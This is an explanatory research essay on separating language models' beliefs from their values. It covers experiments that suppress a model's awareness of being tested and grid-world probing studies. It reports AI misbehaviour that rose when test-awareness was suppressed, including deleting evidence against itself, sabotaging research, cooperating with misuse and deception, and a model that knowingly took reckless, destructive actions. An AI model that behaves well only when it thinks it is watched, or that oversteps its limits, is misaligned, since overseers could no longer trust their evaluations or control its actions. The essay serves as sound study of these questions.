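A language model may behave well because it values behaving well, or because it thinks it is being tested and will gain by passing. Developers have tried to distinguish these explanations by editing the model's belief that it is being tested, much as an experimenter might set a lever-presser's D to 0. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can distinguish tests from ordinary use based on a model's activations.

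In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported experiments with 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Normally, the model said in more than 80 percent of cases that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed different internal representations related to testing, and the model mentioned tests much less often. Suppressing most of these representations led to misbehavior in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8 to 9 percent. Ten random edits of the same strength produced no misbehavior.

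If the model had behaved well only to pass a test, removing its belief that it was being tested should have ended the good behavior. After the edits, it still behaved well in at least 91 percent of scenarios, so most of its conduct resembles that of an agent that values the action. This conclusion assumes that the edits removed the belief. They may only have weakened it, or mainly stopped the model from mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can represent that it is in a test without saying so, and that neither its statements nor its response to steering reliably shows what it represents.

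The cases where the model did misbehave are ambiguous too. Anthropic suggests that the edits may have degraded the model's reasoning, or made it take whatever actions were available without considering their ethics. The representations might also combine awareness of tests with good behavior, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the descriptions used to find some of them didn't mention good or bad conduct. Anthropic also points out that awareness of a test could affect behavior by bringing the model's ethical principles to mind, without giving it a reason to behave.

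The effect also varied between tests. Suppressing awareness raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehavior stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the edits.

These experiments meet part of the standard for a belief edit. The representations respond to signs of a test, and suppressing them sometimes changes behavior more than random edits do. But nobody showed that suppressing them left the model's values unchanged, and the experiments included no matching edit that removed the value the model places on behaving well while preserving its awareness of tests.

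Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppressing similar representations made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic found a larger rise in deception with Claude Opus 4.7 than with earlier models.

Anthropic also examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the 2026 incidents. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and the analysis indicated that it knew at the time that they were transgressive. This is evidence against the explanation that the model mistakenly believed the actions were acceptable. It doesn't show that the model valued the actions themselves, since they were a means to what the user wanted.

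### Looking for beliefs and values in one model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key. In another, the researchers removed the door, so the key no longer helped the model reach the goal. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

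The model could see the whole grid, so it had little reason to expect a door, but its instructions explained what keys and doors were. The researchers used probes to decode how the model represented its own position and the goal's, and which moves it planned. To explain why it pursued useless keys, they would also have to decode whether it expected to need one.

Some of the same researchers later estimated beliefs and values in a single model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,194 decisions by the same model in a grid with a key and a door. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, their probes detected with 100 percent accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. After the reasoning, accuracy was about 89 percent. For the model's exact location, accuracy was only 35 percent before the reasoning and 13 percent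 afterward.

One study estimated a model's values by inverse reinforcement learning. The method computes the value of each state from the model's activations, but it uses the formula that best predicts the model's moves. It correctly predicted 45 percent of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four directions. Because the formula is chosen to fit behavior, the estimates leave open whether the model values an action or believes it still works, which internal evidence was supposed to settle. If a model fetched keys because it wrongly expected a door, this method would lead us to conclude that it valued having keys.

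Okcu and colleagues then measured how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its decoded beliefs. This *belief-action gap* fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, even though the decoded beliefs had become less precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. Its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, and the accuracy of its reported beliefs changed in only 14 of those cases. Wrong reports about the grid therefore explain few of the changes in its preferred move.

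Okcu and colleagues mostly failed to control the model by editing its activations. At one point in the network, a probe could predict well how decided the model was about its next move. But when they steered the activations there toward a particular move, the model switched to it in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random edit. Replacing all the activations at that point with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases. They note that other edits might work better.

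Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. But such a sentence could change what the model believes or wants, or the model could follow it as an instruction.

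Another approach is to build the separation between beliefs and desires into a model from the start. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where other agents are going and lets researchers separately edit the beliefs and desires it attributes to them. When the researchers changed the belief attributed to an agent so that the agent took its destination to be closed, the model consistently lowered that destination's probability, as expected. The effect was only about 0.02 when the model was given a quarter of the agent's path, and it was smaller at the halfway point, probably because the path had become stronger evidence. These beliefs and desires are part of an observer's account of the agent, and the agent itself may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

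The small key-and-hammer models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues would be a good place to look for all four kinds of evidence. Researchers know how probable it is after each failure that the lock has changed, so they could check a belief probe against that probability. They could also train copies of the model that get a small reward for using the key, whether or not it opens the chest, and compare their internals with those of ordinary copies. Lowering the believed chance that the key works should make the ordinary copies switch to the hammer sooner, but shouldn't affect a copy that uses the key only for its own sake. Removing the value placed on using the key should make that copy switch sooner and leave the ordinary copies unchanged.
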